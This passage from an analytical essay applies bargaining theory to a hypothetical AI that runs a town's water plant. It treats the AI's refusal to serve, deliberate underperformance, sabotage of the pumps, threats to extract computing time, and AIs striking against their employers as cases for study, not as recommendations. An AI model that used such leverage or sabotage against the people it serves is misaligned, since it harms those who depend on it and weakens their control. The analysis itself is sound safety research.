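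The *stepwise-inaction* baseline is closest to the withdrawal loss. It is the world in which the agent has done everything it has done so far but does nothing at the current step. In the vase simulation, using this baseline removed the incentive for offsetting. But comparing the two worlds only one step later can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the agent's action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward, assuming that the agent remains inactive, and compare what happens later.

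Delayed effects matter for dependence too. If the AI persuaded the town to stop training apprentices, the loss from a refusal today would hardly change, because the current engineers could still run the plant. A refusal in ten years, when those engineers had retired, might cause a far larger loss. An analyst should therefore estimate the withdrawal loss at future dates as well as today, accounting for what the AI is likely to have changed by then.

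Krakovna and colleagues mention another problem with comparing an agent to one that does nothing. If an AI is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. The AI would escape a penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The withdrawal loss should include the possible crash, since the passengers depend on the driver. But the loss depends on whether the AI lets go of the wheel or pulls over before it stops. The water AI could stop with a chemical valve open, or it could leave everything in a safe position and hand over the controls. Estimates should specify how the AI stops, and if it deliberately chooses a way of stopping that does damage, that damage should be counted as active harm.

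### Threats and withdrawn offers

A withdrawal loss does not show whether a refusal would be wrong. If the AI demands computing time in return for continuing to run the plant, it could be threatening the residents or offering them a service. The American philosopher Robert Nozick's influential account in *Coercion* (1969) defines a threat as a proposal to make people worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Nozick judges "worse" and "better" against what would happen in the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires.

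These two meanings can conflict. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner ought not to beat the slave at all. In another of his cases, a dealer who usually sells drugs to an addict for money will now supply them only if the addict beats someone up. The dealer has no duty to sell drugs, but the proposal is a threat compared with the usual arrangement. When the two meanings conflict, Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient would prefer, so both proposals count as threats.

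The water contract guarantees the residents 90 a year, but they usually receive 100. If the AI said it would reduce the supply to 90 unless they gave it computing time, this would be a threat by Nozick's rule, because they prefer the usual 100. By a purely moral standard, the AI would only be declining to continue a favour, assuming the contract settles what it owes. If it said it would stop the supply altogether, this would be a threat by either standard.

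The withdrawal loss cannot distinguish these cases from an ordinary offer. Suppose a neighbouring town runs its plant by hand for a supply worth 60, and an AI offers to raise this to 100 for a fee. The neighbours would pay up to 40 a year for this improvement. The first town would also concede up to 40 a year to avoid the lasting loss from a refusal, but it would be paying to keep what it already has.

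Under Nozick's rule, an ordinary price rise can count as a threat, because customers prefer the price they usually pay. Using only a moral baseline avoids this problem but requires agreement about who owes what to whom. That is especially difficult with an AI, because it may not be capable of having obligations. The contract might bind only the company that provides the AI.

What the residents are owed affects the withdrawal loss if it changes what they can get after a refusal. If a court would make the provider pay them 20 a year in compensation, they would have 80 instead of 60, and the lasting loss would fall from 40 to 20. If the provider were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the loss would still be 40, even if the refusal clearly broke the contract.

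## When a loss becomes bargaining power

The water AI could extract the town's full withdrawal loss of 40 a year only if the residents believed its offer was final. In an ordinary negotiation the residents can make demands too, because the AI also loses something if they fail to agree. Suppose the town supplies computing time that makes cooperation worth 20 a year to the AI, which would have 10 if it refused. To predict what the residents would concede, we need both sides' losses and a theory of how two parties divide what they gain by agreeing.

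### Dividing the gain from agreement

The American mathematician John Nash proposed the standard theory in 1950. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

$$\max\; (u_H - d_H)(u_A - d_A)$$

Here $u_H$ and $u_A$ are what the residents and the AI get from the agreement, and $d_H$ and $d_A$ are what they get if bargaining fails. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never selects an agreement when another would be better for both parties, it treats parties in identical positions alike, it selects the same agreement whatever units each side uses, and its result doesn't change if agreements it didn't select become unavailable.

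Suppose value is transferable, so a concession that costs the residents 1 is worth 1 to the AI. Cooperation yields 120 in total and refusal yields 70, so agreeing is worth 50. The product is largest when each side gains 25, which leaves the residents with 85 and the AI with 35. The residents therefore concede 15, far less than the 40 they would concede at most. If $L_H$ and $L_A$ are the two sides' losses from a refusal, the concession $c$ is

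$$c = \frac{L_H - L_A}{2} = \frac{40 - 10}{2} = 15$$

The residents concede half the difference between their dependence on the AI and its dependence on them. Emerson called this difference the power advantage, but he did not derive the formula, which follows from Nash's bargaining solution when value is transferable. If the AI stood to lose 40 too, the residents would concede nothing, however badly they needed their water.

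The AI may value the concession more than the residents value what they give up. If each unit they give up is worth 3 to the AI, the concession under Nash's solution rises from 15 to 18.3. But it stays below 20, half the residents' loss, however much the AI values it.

That limit assumes that the two sides are equally good at bargaining. A common extension gives the AI a share $p$ of the gain from agreement and the residents the rest. In Mohseni's model, $p$ represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. With transferable value, the concession becomes

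$$c = p\,L_H - (1-p)\,L_A$$

At $p = 0.8$, the residents concede 30. As $p$ approaches 1, the concession approaches 40, so the withdrawal loss predicts what people will concede only if the AI has all the bargaining power.

### What it costs each side to hold out

Harsanyi argued in 1962 that a measure of A's power over B must include both parties' opportunity costs, meaning what each gives up by choosing one course over another. Several writers had proposed measuring power only by the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. Harsanyi defined the strength of A's power as B's opportunity cost of refusing to comply, and the cost of A's power as A's opportunity cost of trying to influence B.

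Two AIs with the same withdrawal loss can have different bargaining power if one would lose more than the other by refusing to cooperate. Suppose each could inflict a loss of 40 on the town by refusing, but the first would lose nothing itself and the second would lose 39. By the formula for equal division, the first could obtain 20 and the second only 0.5.

Harsanyi explained how such costs produce a particular bargain by drawing on work that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930. In Zeuthen's account, the side less willing to risk a breakdown concedes next. Suppose the AI demands 30 and the residents offer 5. Holding out could get the residents 95 instead of 70, while a breakdown would leave them with 60. They will therefore accept a risk of breakdown of up to (95 − 70)/(95 − 60), or 71 percent. The corresponding figure for the AI is (50 − 25)/(50 − 10), or 62.5 percent,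 so the AI lowers its demand. If each side keeps giving way when its figure is lower, they meet at a concession of 15, as in Nash's solution.

Rausser and Swinnen credit Harsanyi with bringing mathematical reasoning to the study of power, which only sociologists had studied, and with clearing up much of its ambiguity. *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (Harsanyi, 1962), a companion article, extended the strength and amount of power to groups. The distinction is useful for AI because the strength of a system's power can be high when people need it badly, while the amount, meaning how much it actually changes what they do, stays low because it needs them too.

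### Alternatives that people would not take

The backup control system reduces the residents' withdrawal loss from 40 to 15, but its effect on the bargain depends on when they can use it. If they can run it during a dispute and return to the AI once they settle, their deadlock payoff rises from 60 to 85. Agreement is then worth only 25 more than deadlock, and each side gets half of that gain, which leaves the residents with 97.5 and the AI with 22.5.

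Suppose switching to the backup means removing the AI's controllers for good. The backup is then an outside option, and the residents still have to run the plant by hand until they take it. They would get 85 by bargaining without the backup, so threatening to leave for a backup worth 85 gains them nothing, and the division stays at 85 and 35. If the backup were worth 90, the AI would have to match that to keep them.

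| The town's alternative | Residents get | AI gets | Concession | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the plant by hand | 85 | 35 | 15 | 40 |
| Backup worth 85, available during a dispute | 97.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Backup worth 85, available only by leaving | 85 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Backup worth 90, available only by leaving | 90 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, the backup reduces the withdrawal loss by more than half but doesn't change the predicted concession. It would still protect the residents from a tougher bargainer. If the AI could claim 80 percent of the gain, the residents would get 70 without the backup and 85 with it.

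This outside-option principle is based on a model in which two parties take turns making offers. Rejecting an offer causes a delay, during which both receive only their deadlock payoffs. If each round of delay makes what follows worth a tenth less, the side that makes the first offer gets 26.3 of the 50 that the town and the AI can gain, and the other gets 23.7. According to *Behavioural Economics*, a set of university lecture slides, the division approaches Nash's solution as delay reduces the value of what follows by less, provided both sides are equally patient. The outside option affects the division only if one side would rather leave than wait for the next offer.

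Economists had often put outside options into Nash's formula as if they were deadlock payoffs. In the town with a backup that requires leaving for good, this conventional method predicts 97.5 for the residents, while the strategic model predicts 85. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two approaches in a laboratory bargaining game, and the strategic model's predictions did well compared with the conventional ones.

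Later results were less clear-cut. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) tested different combinations of outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargainers often wasted some of the available gain. People without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. But when the theory predicted a difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ in the predicted direction.

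Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, studied agreements that depend on the parties' honesty. Such agreements are closer to the town's position if no court could make the AI keep its side of a bargain. The researchers adapted both methods to people who want to keep their word but find temptation hard to resist. A version of the outside-option principle that took temptation into account clearly predicted the results best.

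People in bargaining experiments also often split the total equally, even when some of them would have done better by refusing. In the town, an equal split of the whole 120 would give each side 60, and the residents would concede their entire withdrawal loss. However, people might not treat an AI as entitled to an equal share.

### Testing dependence in exchange networks

Emerson and his colleague Karen Cook tested his theory in experiments that began a long series. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews that series. The standard design comes from an experiment that Cook, Emerson and two colleagues published in 1983, which used a network of five positions. Each participant held one randomly assigned position for the whole session. Connected participants exchanged offers about how to divide a fixed amount, and both got nothing if they failed to agree in time.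 Each participant could make a deal with only one partner per round. The experimenters restricted what participants knew, to limit the influence of a desire for fairness.

In an earlier experiment, published in 1978, Cook and Emerson separated the value of a relationship from the number of alternatives by giving everyone the same number of possible partners. When all exchanges were equally valuable, the earnings gap between the central participant and the others shrank to a very low level. When exchanges with the central participant were worth more than the others, the gap persisted. Participants with more to lose therefore did worse, as Emerson had predicted.

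Cook and Mary Gillmore tested one of Emerson's balancing operations in a network of three, where the two weaker participants could form a coalition. They often formed one, and did so more often when the imbalance was greater. The coalition and the stronger participant then divided the profits almost equally. This suggests that several towns dependent on the same AI system might do better by negotiating together.

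To predict how much each participant would gain, Cook and Toshio Yamagishi proposed that partners settle where they depend on each other equally. If we measure dependence by what each would lose by turning to the best alternative, this gives the equal gains of Nash's solution. In a network, however, the value of an alternative depends on other people's bargains. Suppose an AI can serve only one of two towns, either arrangement would create 24 to divide, and anyone left out gets nothing. If the first town offers the AI 12, the second has to offer more, and splitting the remaining 12 equally would give the AI 18. The first town then has to beat 18, which raises the AI's share to 21, and the bidding continues until the AI gets almost everything. As the offers rise, the AI has less and less to lose by turning either town down, although each town still has 24 at stake.

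Yamagishi and Cook's 1993 experiment confirmed that participants in strong positions gain more, but the exact amounts are harder to predict. When David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, Cook and Yamagishi's came ninth. The most accurate theory combined an index of participants' positions in the network with their resistance to poor terms. Willer had helped develop that theory, so he was not a neutral judge, but the ranking is still a reason not to treat Cook and Yamagishi's equal-dependence formula as a precise forecast.

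People may also use their power less when they do not bargain openly. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared binding agreements with exchanges in which people do favours without knowing whether the other side will return them. Its experiment partly supported the prediction that people in strong positions would use their power less when exchanging favours. Everyday reliance on an AI often resembles an exchange of favours more than a negotiation. But all these results come from people dealing with other people, and an AI without their restraint might use its power more fully.

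### When the AI also needs people

The water AI would lose half its value by refusing, which is why the residents concede only 15. Mohseni's model examines what happens to such leverage if AI systems come to need people less. It divides one unit of resources between people, who get a share $x$, and AI, which gets the rest. The AI's output is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa\,(1-x) & \text{if } x \ge \bar{x} \\ \theta\,\kappa\,(1-x) & \text{if } x < \bar{x} \end{cases}$$

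where $\kappa$ is the AI's capability and $\bar{x}$ is the share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. The AI's independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its productivity that remains without people. It runs from 0, when the AI cannot produce anything without them, to 1, when it does not need them at all. The water AI, which would keep 10 of its 20, has an independence of roughly one half.

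An AI that doesn't care about people gains from dealing with them only if $\kappa(1-x)$ exceeds $\theta\kappa$, the output it could produce alone with all the resources. It will therefore give them less than $1-\theta$ of the resources. Let $x_h$ be the share people need to be as well off as before AI. An exchange can leave both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other only if

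$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x},\, x_h)$$

Mohseni's computations assume that $x_h$ is $1/s$, where $s$ is how many times more productive AI makes the resources in people's hands. If $s$ is 5, people need a fifth of the resources to match their former level. If $\bar{x}$ is no more than a fifth, exchange can keep them above that level while $\theta$ is below 0.8. When $\theta$ is 0.9, the AI would give them less than a tenth of the resources. Capability cancels out of the condition, so an AI that became a thousand times more capable without becoming more independent would have no more reason to abandon the exchange.

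Meeting this condition does not guarantee people a good bargain. In the town, the residents get $60 + 50(1-p)$. They got 75 when they ran the plant by hand before the AI arrived, so they are better off now only if $p$ is below 0.7.

People can also have leverage if a breakdown would be costly for the AI in other ways. Let $\gamma$ be the output the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce at full productivity with all the resources. An AI that does not care about people will then leave them above their former level only if

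$$x_h < 1 - \theta + \gamma$$

If the AI is fully independent and people need a fifth of the resources, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.2. If people could destroy output worth 30, $\gamma$ would be 0.3 for an AI that can produce 100, which is enough, but only 0.03 for one that can produce 1,000, which is not. Such an arrangement would keep people safe only by threatening the AI, which would be better off without them.

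People's leverage also depends on which of them the AI needs. Mohseni shows that if any of several identical groups could supply what the AI needs, each gets only its disagreement payoff, for the same reason that the two towns bid away their gains. Controlling the supply of computer chips could give the suppliers leverage over AI, but everyone else would depend on how the suppliers used it.

The model assumes, but does not prove, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. Mohseni offers some precedents from other unequal relationships. For example, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about trade between people and AI. They argue that even if AI systems became better than people at every valuable task, people might keep a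 comparative advantage at some, because the AIs' time would be worth more elsewhere.

Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect $\theta$ to stay below 1, but people's contribution also has to be worth more than the share of resources they need. If they added 5 percent to the AI's output and needed 20 percent of the resources, some trade would still be worthwhile, but it would not keep them as well off as before. An AI that needed nothing from people might leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then keep their former standard of living, as long as the AI neither took the resources they use nor outbid them for those resources.

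Once exchange no longer protects people, the model requires the AI to care about them. If $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to people's payoff and $1-\alpha$ the weight it gives to its own output, a fully independent AI must have at least

$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

where $b_H$ is people's payoff before AI, about 0.63 in Mohseni's computations. With $x_h$ at one fifth, the minimum is 0.76 when $\kappa$ is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. These figures depend on the units for the two payoffs. The rise towards 1 also depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, so that it always has a use for more resources.

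Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. For the water system, this means estimating what the AI would lose as well as what the residents would lose. If the AI found another source of computing time and so lost nothing by refusing, the predicted concession would rise from 15 to 20, even though the town's withdrawal loss stayed the same.

### Why a bargain may fail

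Nash's solution assumes that the parties reach an agreement whenever both can gain from one. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines why they might not. He uses a model from the study of war in which fighting destroys resources and some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. He suggests that AI systems might first learn to act together through small joint activities, such as strikes at the companies that employ them.

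A threatened refusal can also become a real one if the two sides disagree about its consequences. If the residents believe they would get 90 during a deadlock and the AI expects to get 35, the two sides together will want at least 125 from any agreement. Only 120 is available, so they cannot agree, even though a deadlock would actually leave them with a combined 70. Goldstein expects such errors to be especially likely with AI because its capabilities are hard to measure.

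Trust is harder to maintain when one side is becoming stronger. An AI that will soon need the town less cannot credibly promise to keep accepting today's terms. In Mohseni's model, people who expect a worse bargain later may halt the development of more independent AI while they still can. If both sides could have gained from continuing, a binding promise about later terms would have avoided that loss. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts so that people and AIs can make enforceable bargains over ordinary goods and services. They don't expect a court to be able to enforce an agreement between people and AIs not to destroy each other.

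### Systems with no aims of their own

Bargaining theory requires a second party that prefers some outcomes to others. The water AI may have no preferences. It might run or stop the plant according to its software, in which case no concession would be worth anything to it. We could still calculate the residents' withdrawal loss, but we would have no value of $u_A$ to put into Nash's formula.

Goldstein avoids this objection by considering only systems that have goals and reason strategically. Mohseni requires less, since a system's preferences in the model only summarise what it reliably does. If an AI regularly stopped work when it had too little computing time and resumed when it got more, we could treat it as preferring more computing time, whatever was going on inside it. This would justify using the model for that pattern of behaviour, but not assuming that the AI would invent new demands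 or hold out for the best terms.

Even if the AI has no aims, whoever directs it can still bargain. Mohseni then treats those people as the second party, and $\alpha$ as their concern for everyone else. For the water system, the second party might be the company that provides the AI, and its profits would replace the AI's payoffs. Suppose the company earns 20 a year from the town and could quickly find another customer worth 19. It would lose only 1 by withdrawing the service, so equal division would let it raise its price by 19.5. The residents would be left with 80.5, less than they would get by bargaining with an AI that had more to lose.

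If a software fault stopped the AI and nobody could repair it, the residents would lose the same 40 a year, but they would have no one to make concessions to.

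## Refusal as a strategic threat

We have assumed so far that if bargaining failed, the residents would get 60 a year and the water AI 10. But the town supplies the AI's computing time and could stop doing so during a dispute, so what each side would get depends on what both choose to do. Harsanyi and the German economist Reinhard Selten distinguished two kinds of threat in 1972, in a passage quoted in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011). Threats are *fixed* if the situation determines what happens without an agreement. They are *variable* if each side can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit itself to one.

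### Choosing a threat

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to variable threats. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe his model as a two-stage process. Each side first declares what it will do if negotiations fail, and these declarations determine the disagreement point. The two sides then cooperate to produce the largest possible total and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

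Let $s$ be the largest total, and let $d_A$ and $d_H$ be what the AI and the residents get if both carry out their threats. The AI ends up with

$$u_A = d_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s - d_A - d_H) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_A - d_H)$$

The threats affect the result only through the difference $d_A - d_H$. The AI therefore wants a threat that makes this difference as large as possible, even if carrying it out would hurt the AI too, and the residents want one that makes it as small as possible. Their interests in choosing threats are completely opposed, so the choice is a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved that every such game has a value, $\delta$. The AI can guarantee a difference of at least $\delta$, and the residents can guarantee that it is no larger, if each side may choose at random among its options. The solution is then

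$$u_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s + \delta), \qquad u_H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s - \delta)$$

In the town, $s$ is 120. Suppose that if the residents cut the AI's resources, they get their fallback and the AI gets 0 whatever it does. Each cell below gives the AI's payoff, then the residents', with the difference in brackets.

| Fallback of 60 | Residents keep supplying the AI | Residents cut its resources |
|---|---|---|
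| AI cooperates | 20, 100 (−80) | 0, 60 (−60) |
| AI refuses | 10, 60 (−50) | 0, 60 (−60) |

If the residents have no power to cut, only the left column is available. The AI picks refusal because −50 is more than −80. The AI's value is then (120 − 50)/2 = 35, the same as with a fixed threat.

If the residents can cut, they will threaten to do so. The difference is then −60 whatever the AI does, so the AI can't guarantee more than that. It can guarantee −60 by threatening to refuse, because the right-hand cell is the worst for it in that row. So $\delta$ is −60 and the AI's value falls to 30.

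Now suppose the town has the backup control system and can run it during a dispute.

| Fallback of 85 | Residents keep supplying the AI | Residents cut its resources |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 20, 100 (−80) | 0, 85 (−85) |
| AI refuses | 10, 85 (−75) | 0, 85 (−85) |

The same reasoning gives a $\delta$ of −75 without the power to cut and −85 with it. The AI's value is 22.5 in the first case and 17.5 in the second.

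| Fallback | Can residents cut? | AI gets | Residents get | Residents concede | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 35 | 85 | 15 | 40 |
| 60 | Yes | 30 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| 85 | No | 22.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 85 | Yes | 17.5 | 102.5 | −2.5 | 15 |

The power to cut doesn't change the withdrawal loss, because the residents depend on the AI as much as before. But it raises the AI's loss in a breakdown from 10 to 20, so the residents concede less. In the last row, the AI has more to lose than the residents, so it makes a concession to them.

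Cutting off the computers is a useful threat only if the AI would lose more from it than the residents would. If the same computers also scheduled the town's ambulances, cutting them off might leave the residents with 45 instead of 60. The difference after a refusal would then be 0 − 45 = −45, which is better for the AI than −50, so the residents would do better not to make the threat. The AI's value would remain 35.

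### Cooperation and competition as separate parts

Kalai and Kalai arrive at the same solution by splitting a game into two. If $A$ is the table of one party's payoffs and $B$ the table of the other's, then

$$(A, B) = \Big(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\Big) + \Big(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\Big)$$

In the first part, both parties always receive the same amount, so they want the same outcome. The second part is a zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, adds the best result in the first part to the minimax value of the second. With a fallback of 60 and the power to cut, the first part gives the AI and the residents 60 each. The second gives the AI −30 and the residents 30, so the AI ends up with 30 and the residents with 90.

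The equal shares in the first part don't let the AI claim what the residents have anyway, though they may look too generous to it. If the residents had another 50 a year from tourism whatever happened, $s$ would rise by 50 and $\delta$ would fall by 50. The AI's value would stay the same, and the residents would keep the whole 50.

One of Kalai and Kalai's examples involves no threat. The first player can do nothing, which gives both players 0, or give up 1 so that the second player gains 3. The largest combined payoff is 2 and neither player has an advantage in the difference game, so each should get 1. The first player gives up 1, and the second pays the first 2.

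Several theorists reached this solution by different routes. Nash, Howard Raiffa, Selten, and Ehud Kalai with Robert Rosenthal each proposed a solution for games with variable threats, and these solutions coincide when two fully informed parties can transfer value freely. That agreement supports the solution as a fair settlement for an arbitrator to recommend, which is how Kalai and Kalai mostly present it. They do not claim it describes what people do.

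### Threat power among many parties

With more than two parties, we also have to ask who might side with whom. Kohlberg and Neyman define the *threat power* of a group $S$ as the largest difference between its own total payoff and everyone else's that it can guarantee:

$$\delta(S) = \max_{x}\,\min_{y}\,\Big(\sum_{i \in S} u_i(x,y) - \sum_{i \notin S} u_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a joint plan for the group and $y$ a joint plan for everyone else. For each group size, from one member up to the whole set, one averages $\delta(S)$ over the groups of that size that include a given party. The party's value is the mean of these averages. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five conditions. One of them, called balanced threats, requires everyone's value to be zero if no group has any threat power and the largest possible total is also zero.

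Suppose the north and south of the town bargain separately. Each gets 50 while the AI works and 30 if it refuses, and neither can cut the AI's resources. The AI gets 20 or 10, as before, and it must serve the whole town or nobody.

- On its own, the AI can guarantee a difference of 10 − 60 = −50 by refusing.
- Together with one half of the town, it does best by cooperating, which gives 20 + 50 − 50 = 20.
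- All three together can produce 120.

The AI's value is therefore (−50 + 20 + 120)/3 = 30. This is less than the 35 it gets from a united town, because a refusal would also hurt any residents who had taken its side. Now suppose the AI can refuse one half while serving the other, and gets 10 from each half it serves and 5 from each half it doesn't. If it sides with the north, it can refuse the south, and together they can guarantee 15 + 50 − 30 = 35. The AI's value rises to (−50 + 35 + 120)/3 = 35, the same as from a united town, so being able to choose whom to refuse restores the leverage it lost when it could only refuse everyone.

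Kohlberg and Neyman's examples concern officials who can extract bribes, but they apply equally to an AI whose cooperation many people need. If one regulator can block the projects of a large number of people, that position is worth about 25 percent of everything the projects would produce, even though the regulator contributes nothing else. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth about 42 percent in total. If either one's approval is enough, the total is only about 8 percent. Two AIs that can replace each other are therefore much less of a danger to the people who need them than two that are both needed, provided they don't act together.

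Knowledge can have threat power too. In another of their examples, two firms can earn 2 between them on average, or 4 if they know which technology the market will favour. A third firm, which has only that knowledge to offer, has a value of 1. If a fourth firm has the same knowledge, the two informed firms get only ⅓ each. Likewise, an AI that alone understood the town's pipes could gain leverage by withholding its knowledge, but it would lose much of that leverage if an engineer understood them too.

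The measure also accounts for the harm a threat would do to the party that makes it. An older approach, due to von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Lloyd Shapley, uses only the total each group can guarantee itself. Kohlberg and Neyman compare the two approaches in a game where player 1 can threaten to reduce both players' payoffs to 0. Player 1's value is 3 out of a total of 6. If carrying out the threat could also lower player 1's payoff by an extra 1, the value falls to 2.5, but the older approach gives 3.5 in both cases. In an earlier version of their work, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), the regulator's position is worth a quarter of the output, but only a sixteenth if blocking the projects brings an expected punishment equal to half of the lost output.

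*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley et al., 2026) extends threat power to Markov games, in which a threat's effects unfold over time.

### Full refusal, partial refusal and harm

Suppose the AI has a third option, doing its job badly. The residents then get a supply worth 64, and the AI collects enough computing time to get 18. The AI's payoff minus the residents' is 18 − 64 = −46, compared with −50 for a full refusal, so the AI's value rises from 35 to 37. It rises because partial refusal hurts the residents only slightly less than full refusal, while the AI loses far less.

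This works only if the residents can't take the AI off the job. If they can, they will threaten to run the plant by hand, which would leave them with 60 and the AI with 10. They would lose 4 and the AI would lose 8, so the difference returns to −50 and the AI's value returns to 35.

Active harm has a much larger effect. If the AI could wreck the pumps and still get 10, the residents would also have 10, so the difference would be 0.

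| What the AI can do | AI's value if residents cannot cut its resources | AI's value if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate or refuse fully | 35 | 30 |
| Also refuse partially, with no way to dismiss it | 37 | 30 |
| Also wreck the pumps | 60 | 30 if cutting stops it in time, 55 if not |

Only the first two rows measure leverage through refusal. The difference between 30 and 55 in the last row depends entirely on whether the residents can act before the AI does its damage, not on how well they could manage without it.

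Kohlberg and Neyman show that taking an option away from a party never raises that party's value. In this model, a safeguard that prevents sabotage therefore can't increase the AI's leverage. For the same reason, a calculation that omits one of the AI's options may understate the AI's value but can't overstate it, so analysts should list the options they included.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

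If the residents rejected the AI's demand, the AI would get 20 by continuing to work and 10 by refusing, so it would do better to keep working. The standard analysis uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each step of a party's plan to be its best choice when the time comes to take it. An AI that cares only about its payoff in a single dispute would not refuse, so the residents should ignore the threat and concede nothing. Nash's model predicts a concession of 15 from the same payoffs because it assumes that the AI has committed itself to refusing.

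Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge this conflict. In their game with the destructive threat, ordinary equilibrium analysis gives player 1 a payoff of 1, because nobody would believe the threat, whereas the value is 3. They argue that people cannot ignore such a threat in a process of open or tacit cooperation. That is reasonable if the parties have some way to commit themselves, but the model doesn't include one.

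Some threats need no commitment because the party making them would carry them out anyway if there were no agreement. In *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (Choi, 2021), two countries can attack terrorists, do nothing, or fortify their own targets, which diverts attacks to the other country. Each country's best threat is to fortify, which is also what it would do without an agreement. Each gets −2 if both fortify and 2 if they agree to attack the terrorists.

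The residents' threat to cut off the AI's resources is easier to believe. Cutting off a cooperating AI would cost them 40 a year, but once it has refused, they have 60 whether they cut it off or not. If the computing time costs them anything, they would save money by cutting it off. If the AI needed nothing from the town, it could get a better deal, and its threat to refuse would be as believable as theirs, because an AI that got 20 whether it worked or not would lose nothing by refusing.

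Repeated bargaining can make a threat worth carrying out even if the AI loses by it at first. If refusing for a year lost the AI 10 and persuaded the residents to concede 15 a year from then on, the AI would recover its loss within the following year. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original model. Busch and Wen, in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, study parties who choose how to treat each other while they negotiate, such as firms renewing a contract.

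A threat has to be believed as well as sincere. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observed that nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats but changed their minds when the time came. The residents are similarly unsure whether an AI would carry out its threat, and they have less experience to guide them.

### Commitments that only an AI could make

AI systems might solve the problem of commitment in ways that people can't. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) considers two AIs that dispute a resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to a program that determines its demands and what it will do if they fail to agree. Developers might make such a commitment through further training, and let others verify it with tools that inspect the model's inner workings.

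These commitments can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other side's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two sides disagree. An AI might also avoid learning what the other side has committed to, so that the other side gains nothing by committing first.

Like Nash, DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. But DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the two sides' expectations match, so both may commit to demands that can't be met together. Suppose the water AI committed to accepting no less than 45 a year and the residents to accepting no less than 90, for a total of 135 when only 120 is available. If each side then carried out its threat, the residents would get 60 and the AI nothing, whereas Nash's solution would have given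 the residents 90 and the AI 30. Better means of commitment could therefore make refusals more common as well as more believable.

One proposal for making failed bargaining less harmful is for developers to give an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim for others to threaten instead of something people care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses test threats such as spending money on bubble wrap and never using it. The approach suits an AI that bargains on people's behalf, but it would not help residents whose water supply the other side threatens to stop.

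### Private information and value that does not transfer

The calculations also assume that both sides know all the payoffs. If the residents could convince the AI that their fallback was worth 85 when it was really worth 60, they could get 102.5 instead of 90. Kalai and Kalai extend their value to private information, but only about facts that everyone can check afterwards, such as the weather or the state of a market. They call this restriction severe, and it excludes private information about how much the residents would mind losing their water.

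Private information may help less in practice than in theory. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language models bargain when one side knew more than the other. The less informed side captured most of the gain, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. The informed side's false claims were not credible enough to move the price. The other side's opening figure escaped scrutiny because it contained no claim to doubt.

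The result also depends on the assumption that value is transferable. If the AI gains 3 for every 1 the residents give up, we can no longer add their payoffs directly. Choi describes a standard remedy: rescale one side's payoffs until the two are in comparable units. Here we multiply the residents' payoffs by 3, so cooperation is worth 300 to them and the fallback 180. The largest total is 320. Without the power to cut, the residents concede 18.3, as they did with a fixed threat. With it, $\delta$ is −180 and the AI gets 70, so the residents concede 16.7. The power to cut now reduces their concession by less than 2 a year, compared with 5 before, because the 10 that the AI could lose is worth only 3.3 in the residents' original units.

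### Do language models keep to what they announce?

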